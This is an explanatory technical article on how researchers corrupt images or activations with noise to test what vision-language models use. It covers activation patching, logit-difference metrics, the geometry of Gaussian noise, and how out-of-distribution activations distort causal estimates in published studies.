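# Noise injection and out-of-distribution corruption in the causal analysis of vision-language models

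## How activations are changed to test what a vision-language model uses

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. If a VLM correctly answers the question "What colour is the bus?" about a photograph, we cannot tell from the answer alone what information it used. It may have used the pixels that show the bus, other parts of the scene, or nothing in the image, since a language model trained on text associates London buses with red.

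To separate these cases, researchers damage the image, or the vectors that the network computes from it, and record how the answer changes. Random noise is a convenient way to do this because it works on any image and needs no second picture. However, a network that receives noise may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing visual information.

### From image to answer

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a compact description of the path an image takes through them. The encoder, typically a vision transformer, divides the image into small square patches and computes one vector per patch, v₁ to v_N. The projector P, a small network, converts these into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are the visual tokens. The model joins them to the text vectors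 t₁ to t_T in a single sequence,

X = [P(v₁), …, P(v_N), t₁, …, t_T],

and processes the sequence layer by layer.

At each layer, the model computes a new vector for each position in the sequence. This vector is called an activation, hidden state or internal representation. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. A mask restricts attention to earlier positions, so information can flow from an image at the start of the prompt to the words of the question and on to the last position, but not back. The model uses the final activation at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token of the answer.

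Real systems depart from this scheme in ways that affect experiments. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models in which a two-layer MLP merges each 2×2 block of encoder features into one visual token. These models also add features from three levels of the encoder directly to the activations of the first three language-model layers, a method called DeepStack, so the image enters Qwen3-VL at several places.

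Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, fed these entries two versions of one photograph that differed only in the colour of one object. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the object at the deeper entries alone changed 63% of the answers about it, while recolouring it at the input alone changed 5%. In two Qwen3-VL models, recolouring it at the input entry changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring it at the deeper entries changed none. Corrupting only the input tokens therefore leaves the deeper entries as another route to the answer, and it can also change how much that route matters. When Du and colleagues gave the deeper entries of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL a conflicting stripe orientation, 20% of answers switched if the input entry was clean and 81% if it was mildly blurred.

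The other main type of VLM uses cross-attention. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) compares it with inserting visual tokens into the text sequence, which the paper describes as the dominant design. In a cross-attention model, dedicated layers let the text positions attend to the visual tokens, which never join the text sequence. The early large VLM Flamingo popularised this approach. In its plain form, it leaves the visual tokens unchanged from layer to layer, whereas an insertion model rewrites them at every layer. In MOSS-VL, a recent cross-attention model, 12 of the 48 decoder layers attend to the image and the other 36 operate on text alone (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026). An experiment can therefore change a visual token's activation at any layer of an insertion model's language model, whereas a cross-attention model has one set of image vectors that act through a limited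 number of layers.

### Why decoding does not show use

An older method studies activations without changing them. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations, such as an object's colour. If the probe does well on new examples, this suggests that the activations contain information about the property. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that the model's later layers may never use that information, and that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise even when the information is absent.

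In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help the encoders make the right judgement. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one encoder with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% when the same encoder was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to about 61% when Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random starting values.

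*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read from activations and what affects the prediction. It studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations between images did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe found little about the count, but swapping the activations of a single object could change the prediction from 1 to 2. Because the network was a small classifier with synthetic inputs, the experiment shows that such mismatches can occur but does not measure how often they occur in VLMs.

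*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) combined the two approaches in VLMs, using questions about diagrams. It located positions where a probe could read a property, replaced the activations there with the average over the dataset, and measured the accuracy of the answers. Accuracy fell for node colour, node shape and edge colour in all four models tested, so the decodable information did contribute to those answers. The test was uninformative for the number of edges in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, because the probe succeeded at every position in most layers, leaving no separate positions to serve as a control.

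Replacing activations in this way is an intervention. The reasoning behind it goes back at least to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which proposed removing a property from a representation and measuring the effect on the model's main task. If the model relied on the property, its performance should drop. This inference is valid only if the removal takes away the property and little else.

### Necessity and sufficiency

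Interventions can test whether a component, such as an activation, an attention head, or a group of visual tokens, is necessary or sufficient for a model's answer. The component is necessary if the model stops giving the answer when the experimenter corrupts only that component. It is sufficient if restoring it alone in a corrupted run makes the model give the answer again.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two tests "noising" and "denoising". Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test necessity, and denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. The term "noising" can be misleading because the corrupted activations may come from an ordinary second input with no random noise.

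Corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose a late component C produces the right answer only if it receives an object's location from A and its colour from B. Corrupting either A or B in a clean run destroys the answer, so both are necessary. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not recover the answer, because B is still corrupted. Suppose instead that A and B both carry the colour and C needs only one of them. Restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect, so an experimenter who ran only the necessity test would wrongly conclude that A and B are irrelevant.

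Redundancy of this kind is probably common in VLMs. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, restored groups of components in five VLMs, first one at a time and then all together. The joint effect averaged 0.32 times the sum of the sizes of the individual effects, and never exceeded 0.69 times. Networks can also compensate for damage during the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that become active when the usual head fails, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. If damaging one component has no effect, this is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

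Both properties also hold only relative to the contrast between the clean and the corrupted input. If the clean image shows a green banana and the corrupted image shows the same banana in yellow, the experiment traces colour. If the corrupted image is random noise, the experiment traces everything the noise removed, including the colour, shape, background and presence of any recognisable picture.

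### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching overwrites an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they called it causal tracing, to find where a language model retrieves facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Researchers can apply the same procedure to a VLM.

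1. **Clean run.** Give the model the original image and question. Store the activations at every layer and position, and record the output.
2. **Corrupted run.** Damage the image input, for example by adding noise to the visual tokens, and run the model again on the same question.
3. **Patched run.** Repeat the corrupted run with the same damage, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the activation with the stored clean one. All later layers then compute from this mixture.

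The experimenter repeats the third run for each component of interest, which yields a map of where restoration helps. Let M be a number that measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer. Then

total effect = M(clean) − M(corrupted)

indirect effect = M(patched) − M(corrupted)

fraction restored = indirect effect / total effect.

The total effect is how much the corruption changed the output, and the indirect effect is how much of that change the one restored component undoes. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer as M. Over 1,000 factual statements in the language model GPT-2 XL, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points at the best layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the percentage restored, where 0 means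 no recovery beyond the corrupted run and 100 means full recovery of the clean prediction.

The fraction can fall outside that range. A negative value means that the clean activation pushed the model further from the correct answer. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found negative values in every VLM it examined and suggested that some activations, once isolated from their original run, are incompatible with the computation around them. The fraction also becomes unstable when the total effect, its denominator, is close to zero, so a published fraction is hard to judge unless the total effect is reported too.

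Choosing where to patch is harder in VLMs than in text-only models. Studies of language models often restore only the last position in the sequence. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that this fails in VLMs because visual information is spread over many image tokens, and that patching the whole sequence gives very different results. It also found that patching only the text tokens changed 0 to 2% of answers across nine models. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, for questions about relations between objects, information passed from the image tokens to the question's words and then to the last position. The words did not play this role in object recognition. The small effect of patching text tokens may therefore reflect the task more than a general property of VLMs.

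*Pathways* also patched three neighbouring layers at once, in case single layers held too little of the information to show an effect. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that patching a window of layers typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, so the result applies to the whole window, not to the layer at its centre.

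### A worked example

For example, a model might be shown a photograph of an unripe, green banana and asked "What colour is the banana?". The correct answer is "green", and the chosen wrong answer is "yellow", the usual colour of bananas and the one a model might give without an image. The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "green" minus the logit of "yellow". All numbers in this example are invented.

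| Run | Logit difference | Probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.98 |
| Corrupted | −1 | 0.27 |
| Patched | 2 | 0.88 |

Measured in logit differences, the total effect is 4 − (−1) = 5 and the indirect effect is 2 − (−1) = 3. The patch restores 3/5, or 60%, of the total effect.

The last column assumes that "green" and "yellow" are the only possible answers, so the probability of "green" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit difference. For the same three runs, the total effect becomes 0.98 − 0.27 = 0.71 and the indirect effect becomes 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61, so the patch restores 86% of the total effect.

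*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports experiments of this type using pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. The researchers copied activations in both directions between runs in which the model answered from the picture and runs in which it answered from prior knowledge. They measured both the change in logit difference and how often the top answer flipped.

### Why the choice of metric matters

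The 60% and 86% figures differ because probability is a nonlinear function of the logit difference. Suppose one component in the banana example adds 1 to the logit difference. In logits, this is always 20% of the total effect. In probabilities, a step from −1 to 0 raises "green" from 0.27 to 0.50, about a third of the total effect, while a step from 3 to 4 raises it from 0.95 to 0.98, about 4%. The same contribution can therefore look large or negligible in probabilities, depending on the logit difference the other components produce. The online version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes most patching effects as linear and additive in logits, which is the main reason to prefer the logit difference when comparing components.

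Accuracy is an even coarser metric because it depends only on whether the answer is right. The patched banana run gives the right answer, so the patch restores 100% of the accuracy. A patch that raised the logit difference from −1 to −0.1 would restore 0%, because the answer would still be wrong.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda studied a task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names. One attention head was known to lower the score of the correct name. Their corruption had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and this metric missed the head, while the logit difference detected it. They also recommend the logit difference because it cancels any effect that raises both candidates' scores equally. In the banana case, a component that favours colour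 words in general would not count as evidence about green.

Because of that cancellation, the logit difference can miss a change in the model's answer. Noise may drive the model towards "purple", or towards a sentence that does not answer the question, and the logits of "green" and "yellow" may then fall together. A logit difference near zero would suggest that the model is split between the two colours when it is unlikely to output either. Recording the generated answer and the combined probability of the two candidates as well is safer. A logit difference also requires a particular wrong answer to compare with the correct one, and noise does not supply one, as Zhang and Nanda note for language models. They had to borrow one from a matched prompt. An image of a yellow banana would supply "yellow" directly.

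### The natural distribution

If corruption stops the network from working normally, no metric can make up for it. Normal here means within the natural distribution, which is the range and combinations of activations that the model produces on real inputs. An activation that the model would not produce on real inputs is out-of-distribution, or divergent. Combinations matter because an activation can have an ordinary value in each dimension and still be a vector that no real image would produce. They also matter across positions, since a patched run places one clean activation among corrupted ones, and there may be no image that produces both. Researchers must also decide which inputs count as real, because activations that are typical for scanned documents may be very unusual for photographs.

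The logit difference of −1 in the corrupted banana run has two possible explanations. The noise may have erased the evidence that this banana is green, so that the network still works normally but falls back on the usual colour of bananas. The drop of 5 then measures the visual information that the model had been using. Alternatively, the noise may have produced activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, so that attention goes to the wrong positions and the layers can no longer process even the information that survived. The drop would then reflect disruption of the network. Zhang and Nanda suspect that something like this happens under noise in language models, though they call their evidence tentative. The patched run can't distinguish between these explanations, because a restoration of 60% could mean either that the colour information returned or that patching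 partly repaired the disrupted network.

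## How noise is injected, and what published studies did

To corrupt the banana photograph with noise, an experimenter must decide where to inject the noise in the model, whether to add it to the original values or replace them with it, how large to make it, whether to use the same noise for all tokens, and how many random draws to average. Each decision changes what the experiment can establish. Published studies differ in these choices, and some do not report them all.

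### Pixels, visual tokens or deeper layers

Noise on the pixels passes through the image encoder, the projector and the language model. If the answer changes, the experimenter learns that it depended on this chain, but not which part failed. Noise on the visual tokens leaves the encoder untouched, so it tests how the language model uses what the encoder supplied. Noise at a deeper layer tests only the computation after that layer. The text positions may already have taken up visual information by then, so noise at layer 20 can have a small effect even if the model used the image heavily at layer 10. Some researchers also add noise to latent visual tokens, the continuous vectors that certain models generate in place of words while reasoning.

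Pixel noise can be less destructive than it looks. The first step of a vision transformer is a weighted sum over the pixels of each patch, and independent noise largely cancels in such sums. In a patch of 14×14 pixels, the average colour shifts by only about 1/14 of the noise's standard deviation. Noise with three times the standard deviation of the image's own pixel values therefore shifts the average colour by about 0.2 of the image's standard deviation. Noise that makes a green banana unrecognisable to a person may leave its colour largely intact, even though edges and fine texture disappear. Clipping the noisy values to the valid range alters the average colour more, because it pulls bright and dark areas towards mid-grey.

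Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added Gaussian noise (random values from a normal distribution) to whole images to find where two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, process objects. They took 500 labelled photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, asked the models whether each one contained an object that was in fact present, and recorded the probability of "yes". They then restored the attention output, the MLP output or the whole hidden state, one layer and one group of tokens at a time. The groups included the visual tokens showing the object, the words naming it, and the last token of the prompt.

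Restoring attention outputs at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model gathers visual and textual information there. Attention from the last token to the object also rose sharply around layer 15 of 32. This measurement fits their conclusion and does not depend on patching.

However, the correct answer to every question was "yes". A component that raises the probability of "yes" for any object would look as if it carried visual information, and the study would need questions about absent objects to tell the two apart. Li and colleagues also do not report the scale of the noise or the number of draws, so readers cannot calculate how much of the image survived. They report only one kind of corruption.

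Their main supporting evidence comes from a second experiment on undamaged images. They injected the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the layers with the highest restoration scores into later layers. On yes/no questions about objects, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 78.96% to 85.17%. Accuracy was 78.46% when they confined the injection to the first ten layers and 80.42% when they confined it to the last ten. This supports the importance of the middle layers, but it is weaker evidence for the individual restoration scores, because accuracy was still 84.42% without the weights based on those scores.

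### Adding noise or replacing the original

If the experimenter adds noise, the original values are still part of the sum, so a model that continues to answer correctly may be using what survived. If the experimenter replaces the values, a correct answer must come from elsewhere, such as the wording of the question, the model's prior knowledge, or another route by which the image enters. A small effect after replacement is therefore better evidence that the model did not use the image than a small effect after adding noise.

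Replacing an image with noise can still preserve some information. In *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether images help multilingual VLMs convert non-English text into English-like internal representations. For each of 100 COCO photographs, they generated a noise image by drawing every pixel's red, green and blue values from normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations as those channels in the photograph. The noise image had the same dimensions as the photograph and produced the same number of visual tokens at the same positions.

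The models also received a caption in one of seven languages and an instruction to judge whether it matched the picture. At each layer, the researchers applied the model's output layer to the text activations (the logit lens) and measured the share of text tokens that decoded to English words. They also measured the cosine similarity between the average activations for the text and for its English version.

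In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of English tokens over layers 1 to 10 was 0.016 percentage points lower with the real image than with noise. In the 13-billion-parameter version, it was 1.18 points higher with the real image. The differences in six other models ranged from −1.1 to +0.9 points. Du, Liang and colleagues took this as evidence that the early translation happens with little visual guidance.

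Disruption by noise is less likely to explain a near-zero effect than a large one, so this use of noise is relatively safe. The design still limits the conclusion in two ways. The caption already described the scene in words, so the models may not have needed the image for the translation. The share of English tokens also depends only on the language of the decoded words, so it would stay the same if the image changed a decoded word from "laptop" to "table".

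Du, Liang and colleagues do not assume that the noise removes every visual signal that could be decoded, and they acknowledge that it introduces a distribution shift. The noise image keeps the photograph's average colour and contrast. If a green banana filled the frame, the noise would have a greenish cast, which might be enough to answer the question about its colour. The image is also highly unnatural because its neighbouring pixels are independent, whereas those in a photograph tend to be similar. As a result, every patch has nearly the same average colour.

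### The geometry of additive noise

For noise on tokens or activations, a short calculation shows how far the corrupted vector lies from the original. Let x be an activation with d dimensions whose values have a mean of roughly zero and a standard deviation of σ. Let ε be independent noise with a standard deviation of kσ in each dimension. The squared lengths of the two vectors are then

|x|² ≈ dσ² and |ε|² ≈ k²dσ².

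The dot product x·ε is a sum of d terms with random signs. These mostly cancel when d is large, so x and ε are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras,

|x + ε| ≈ √(1 + k²) · |x|.

The cosine similarity between the noisy vector and the original is

cos(x, x + ε) = x·(x + ε) / (|x| |x + ε|) ≈ 1 / √(1 + k²).

| Noise scale k | Length relative to the original | Cosine similarity to the original | Original's share of squared length |
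|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1.73 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.20 | 4% |

With 4,096 dimensions, these values hardly vary from draw to draw. At k = 3, about 95% of draws give a cosine similarity between 0.29 and 0.34.

A similarity of 0.32 is far above chance, because two unrelated vectors with 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Someone with a list of thousands of unrelated candidate vectors could almost always identify the original from its noisy version. Noise at three standard deviations therefore leaves the information in place but makes it hard for the network to use. If the answer changes, this shows only that the model could not use the signal in this form.

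The assumptions of this calculation don't hold for real activations. If all tokens share a large non-zero mean, that mean adds to the vector's length but not to its standard deviation, so the noise is smaller relative to the whole vector. But the noise is still k times as large as the part of the vector that distinguishes one image from another.

A few dimensions may also have a much larger variance than the rest. Suppose that 1% of the dimensions account for 90% of the variance, and that the experimenter uses one pooled standard deviation to set the noise. At k = 3, the noise is then more than nine times the natural standard deviation in most dimensions, but only about a third of the natural standard deviation in the few high-variance ones. The overall cosine similarity would still be 0.32, although nearly all the surviving signal would be in those few dimensions. Scaling the noise separately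 for each dimension avoids this imbalance.

### What layer normalisation does to the remaining signal

Before attention and before the MLP, most current language models normalise each activation. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's values, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A common variant omits the subtraction. Leaving the learned parameters aside, a clean vector becomes x/σ, and a noisy one becomes

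(x + ε) / (σ√(1 + k²)).

Normalisation therefore removes the excess length but also shrinks the signal. At k = 3, the original pattern enters the next computation at 0.32 times its usual strength, together with noise at 0.95 times the usual standard deviation. Suppose an MLP neuron responds to "green" when the signal along a certain direction exceeds half its normal value. It now receives about a third of the normal value plus a random amount, so whether it responds depends largely on the noise.

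In these models, the excess length remains in the unnormalised running vector, to which each layer adds its attention and MLP outputs. Those outputs are about their usual size because the model computes them from normalised inputs, but the running vector is 3.16 times its clean length, so each update turns it less than it would turn a clean vector. How long this imbalance lasts depends on the size of the updates relative to the original activation, which varies between models and layers.

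### Why three standard deviations

The three-sigma recipe comes from the causal-tracing experiments of Meng and colleagues. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, the vectors that enter the first layer of GPT-2 XL. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in a body of text. With ten noise samples per prompt, it reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

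They chose this scale because noise of only one standard deviation made the total effect very small, which left little for a restored activation to recover. This is geometrically plausible, since at k = 1 the original still accounts for half of the squared length. However, a scale chosen because it produces a large drop does not necessarily leave the rest of the network working normally.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the form of the corruption. In one test, they extended the noise to the token after the subject's name, to check whether the last token of the name had appeared important only because it was the last one corrupted. The effects became somewhat weaker but remained concentrated at the last token of the name, and the researchers describe the results as substantially the same.

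In a second test, they replaced the Gaussian distribution with a uniform one between −3σ and +3σ. The effects were smaller but still large enough to trace. This test changed the scale of the noise as well as its shape, because the uniform distribution has a standard deviation of only 1.73σ. According to the table above, this raises the cosine similarity between the noisy and original vectors from 0.32 to 0.50, which could by itself explain the smaller effects.

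The third test used Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, which makes the noise largest in the directions in which real embeddings differ most. The effects were again smaller than with the standard recipe but large enough for tracing. Ordinary noise at k = 1 has about the same overall variance but produced very small effects, so the direction of the noise seems to matter as well as its size. However, it is unclear from the description whether the covariance-matched noise was added to the embeddings or replaced them.

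These tests are the best early evidence in favour of noise. A result that holds when the noise's distribution changes is unlikely to be an artifact of the Gaussian shape. However, Meng and colleagues compared the distributions only by plotting the traces, and did not quantify how well the important layers agreed. All three tests also applied random noise to the embeddings of a text-only model, so they could not reveal a distortion common to all such noise.

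### Three-sigma noise on every visual token

In their study of object hallucination, Liu and colleagues applied this method to five VLMs. They added Gaussian noise to all visual tokens at layer 0, with a standard deviation three times that of the clean visual tokens. They computed this value separately for each sample, so images with more varied tokens received more noise. The questions came from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture, and the metric was the logit difference.

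They restored each attention and MLP component in turn and compared its indirect effect on questions the model had answered correctly with its effect on questions where the model had hallucinated an object. They assigned components with larger effects on correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway", and those with larger effects on hallucinations to a "hallucination pathway". The two pathways together contained 26 to 48 components per model. Grounding components lay mostly in the middle and later layers, and hallucination components in the early layers and at the boundaries of the network.

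The average effect of the grounding components was positive when the model had answered correctly and negative when it had hallucinated. Liu and colleagues suggest that hallucination redirects what these components encode. A simpler possible explanation is that the change of sign comes from the patching procedure. When the clean run gives the wrong answer, restoring any component that transmits that answer will push the corrupted run towards it, even if the component has no special property.

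Liu and colleagues verified that the noise reduced accuracy to about 50% in all five models, which is chance level for yes/no questions. They interpret this as evidence that the noise destroyed the visual information, but a model that answers "no" to every question also scores 50% on a balanced set. For example, when they set the outputs of the grounding components to zero, four models fell to 50% accuracy and no longer reported any absent objects, which is what answering "no" throughout would produce. Reporting the share of "yes" answers under noise would show whether the models were guessing or giving the same answer every time.

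The evidence for the hallucination components is stronger because part of it comes from clean images. Liu and colleagues scaled down the outputs of these components and tested the models on 400 questions not used to choose the settings. Hallucinations fell by 40 to 76%, while accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen components slightly increased hallucinations on average in all three models where they tried this. The logit lens also supported the division into pathways in four of the five models, all but Llama-3.2-Vision. These checks show that the selected components matter, but not that another corruption would have selected the same ones.

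Liu and colleagues describe applying the corruption at layer 0. If this left the deeper DeepStack entries in Qwen3-VL clean, the "corrupted" run still contained an intact copy of visual information. The fall in accuracy suggests that this copy was not enough on its own to keep the answers correct, but it might have contributed to the recovery when the experimenters restored a component.

### Whether tokens share the same noise

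A photograph typically produces hundreds of visual tokens, many of which carry similar information. If each receives independent noise, the model can recover part of the signal by averaging across them. Averaging n tokens with the same signal divides the noise by √n. For an object that covers 36 tokens, averaging reduces noise at k = 3 to the equivalent of k = 0.5 and raises the cosine similarity to the original from 0.32 to 0.89. Real attention will usually recover less, because the noise also disturbs the attention weights. Still, three-sigma noise can corrupt a large object less than it corrupts a name of two or three tokens, so the experimenter needs to measure its effect for each task.

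If all tokens receive the same noise vector, averaging across tokens does not reduce the noise. At k = 3, two originally unrelated tokens then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the model receives nearly identical tokens. The differences between tokens are unchanged, though, because subtracting one token from another cancels the noise. A component that compares neighbouring patches could still find an object's edge. Shared noise therefore mainly hides what each token contains, while independent noise also obscures how tokens differ.

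In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) introduced the first causal-tracing tool for a VLM. They studied BLIP, in which a question encoder attends to the image through cross-attention and passes its output to an answer decoder. They used questions about colour, which BLIP answered with 80% accuracy. They multiplied the image's 577 patch embeddings by noise instead of adding it. For each image, they sampled a "single instance" from a normal distribution with mean 1 and an adjustable standard deviation ν, which they set to 5.

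Their description does not settle whether this instance was one number or an array of numbers. One of their formulas writes the corrupted embedding as the original times ν, which suggests a single number, but the formula does not match the sampling procedure exactly. The difference is fundamental:

- **One number for the whole image.** Every embedding keeps its direction or, if the number is negative, reverses it. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, about 42% of draws are negative. A positive number removes no information about the image, and layer normalisation would cancel it completely. If the model does not normalise the embeddings before cross-attention, the number rescales both the attention scores and the content that attention retrieves.
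- **One number per dimension, shared by all patches.** Each embedding then has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.20 to its original, as with additive noise at k = 5. The distortion is the same everywhere, so patches that were identical remain identical.
- **A separate number for each dimension and patch.** The similarity to the original is again about 0.20, but identical patches no longer match.

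In the first case, the experiment mostly tests how BLIP handles image embeddings of the wrong size or sign, while in the third it comes much closer to hiding the image. Building on the result requires first checking the released code to see which operation it performs.

Palit and colleagues found that restoring a state had a substantial effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and in the last three layers of the decoder. They suggest that either vision becomes relevant only at the end or the final layers override what earlier layers computed. The second interpretation fits the architecture better, because when the experimenter restores an early state in the question encoder, later cross-attention layers read the corrupted image again and can undo the repair. No further corruption enters after the last layer, so effects could be concentrated there even if BLIP used the image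 throughout.

Their main check varied ν from 0.1 to 30 on 200 examples, with ten runs for each. The average fraction restored generally declined as the noise grew, and was negative at a few settings. They chose ν = 5 as a compromise between noise so weak that restoration was trivial and noise so strong that it was impossible. They acknowledged that the role of the noise factor was unclear and asked why stronger noise did not always reduce performance. The sweep shows how sensitive the restoration score is to the scale of this corruption, but it cannot identify a scale at which the score measures visual information alone.

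### How many draws to average

The indirect effect varies from one noise sample to the next, even when the corrupted and patched runs share the same sample, because one sample may push the model towards "yellow" and another towards "green".

Suppose that an experiment uses N images and m noise samples per image. Let B be the standard deviation of the true effect between images, and W the standard deviation between noise samples for the same image. The standard error of the average effect is

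√(B²/N + W²/(Nm)).

With invented values of B = W = 2 logits and N = 1,000, the standard error is 0.09 with one noise sample per image and 0.07 with ten. For an average over many images, additional images therefore help more than additional noise samples. For a claim about a single photograph, such as a map of the layers that matter for one picture of a banana, the standard error is W/√m. This falls from 2 logits with one sample to 0.63 with ten, so a map based on one sample may mostly reflect the particular noise drawn.

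Meng et al. and Palit et al. both used ten noise samples. Li et al. and Liu et al. do not mention repeated sampling in their protocols. This matters little for their averages over hundreds of images but would matter for individual examples. Researchers who report the fraction restored should divide the average indirect effect by the average total effect, so that a few draws with a total effect near zero do not dominate the result. More draws reduce only random error. If every draw disrupts the network in the same way, the averaged effect still includes that disruption.

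## How unnatural activations give misleading causal effects

An out-of-distribution activation can bias a causal estimate upward or downward, depending on what happens inside the network and on whether the experimenter corrupts a component in a clean run or restores it in a corrupted run.

| What goes wrong | Corrupting a component in a clean run | Restoring a component in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
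| Later components stop working | Overstates its importance | Understates its importance |
| The intervention switches on a hidden pathway | Overstates its importance if the pathway changes the answer, understates it if the pathway keeps the answer right | Overstates its importance if the pathway produces the expected answer |
| The model treats the noise as a picture of something | Errs towards whichever answer the imagined content favours | Errs in either direction, because the baseline run has shifted |
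| The effect depends on the context | A zero effect may not hold for other inputs | A full restoration may not hold for other inputs |

A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention and then affects the output. The term comes from *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which gives example circuits small enough to check every step by hand.

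### Why matched noise can still be unnatural

As a precaution, researchers often give the noise the same mean and standard deviation as the values it replaces, as Du, Liang and colleagues did for their noise images. This noise does not reproduce how the values vary together.

A calculation with two numbers shows how much this can matter. Let x₁ and x₂ be two coordinates of an activation, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that their correlation on real inputs is ρ = 0.99. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a point is, given the variances and the correlation:

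D² = (x₁ + x₂)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (x₁ − x₂)² / (2(1 − ρ)).

For natural points, each term averages 1, so D² averages 2. For independent noise with the same means and variances, (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² both average 2, which gives

E[D²] = 1/1.99 + 1/0.01 ≈ 100.5.

Each coordinate of the noise looks ordinary by itself, but the difference between the two coordinates has a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.14 on real inputs. If the natural points follow a normal distribution, fewer than one in five noise points falls inside the ellipse that contains 95% of the natural points. With ten independent pairs of this kind, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1,005 for noise and 20 for natural points, and almost no noise vector looks natural in all ten pairs.

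Noise with the full covariance of real activations, which Meng and colleagues tried in one of their robustness tests, avoids this mismatch but can still produce activations that no real input would. Suppose the natural points lie on a circle of radius √2, and their coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0. Every natural point then has D² = 2. Normal noise with the same covariance also has an average D² of 2, yet 39% of it falls within a distance of 1 from the centre, where there are no natural points. The centre itself has D² = 0, so by this measure it is the least unusual point.

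Combining parts of activations from different real inputs can cause the same problem. Grant and colleagues consider natural activations that fill a disc. A point that takes its first coordinate from the disc's right edge and its second from the top lies outside the disc, at 1.41 times the radius from the centre. They prove that the only convex regions that avoid this are boxes aligned with the coordinate axes. In language models, they also measured departures from the natural distribution under three common interventions, none of which used random noise.

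### When later components stop working

The effect of an unnatural activation depends on how later components respond to it. Attention is vulnerable because its softmax exponentiates the scores before turning them into weights. In the banana example, suppose one visual token carries the colour, and a head at the last position gives it a score of 4 and each of 99 other tokens a score of 0. The colour token then receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + 99), or 36%, of the attention. Now suppose noise gives the other 99 tokens random scores with a standard deviation of 2. A few of these scores will be high, and the exponential magnifies them. Even if the experimenter restores the colour token and its score of 4, its share of the attention is typically only about 8%.

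If the colour token added 3 to the logit difference in the clean run, it now adds about 0.7. With a total effect of 5, the experimenter would report that the token restores 14% of the effect instead of 60%, and might conclude that it hardly matters. This is a false negative, because the head that should read the restored colour no longer works properly.

The same weakness produces false positives when the experimenter adds noise to one token in a clean run. If the noisy token receives a high attention score, it draws attention away from the colour token. The answer may then change even though the noisy token contained no information relevant to the question.

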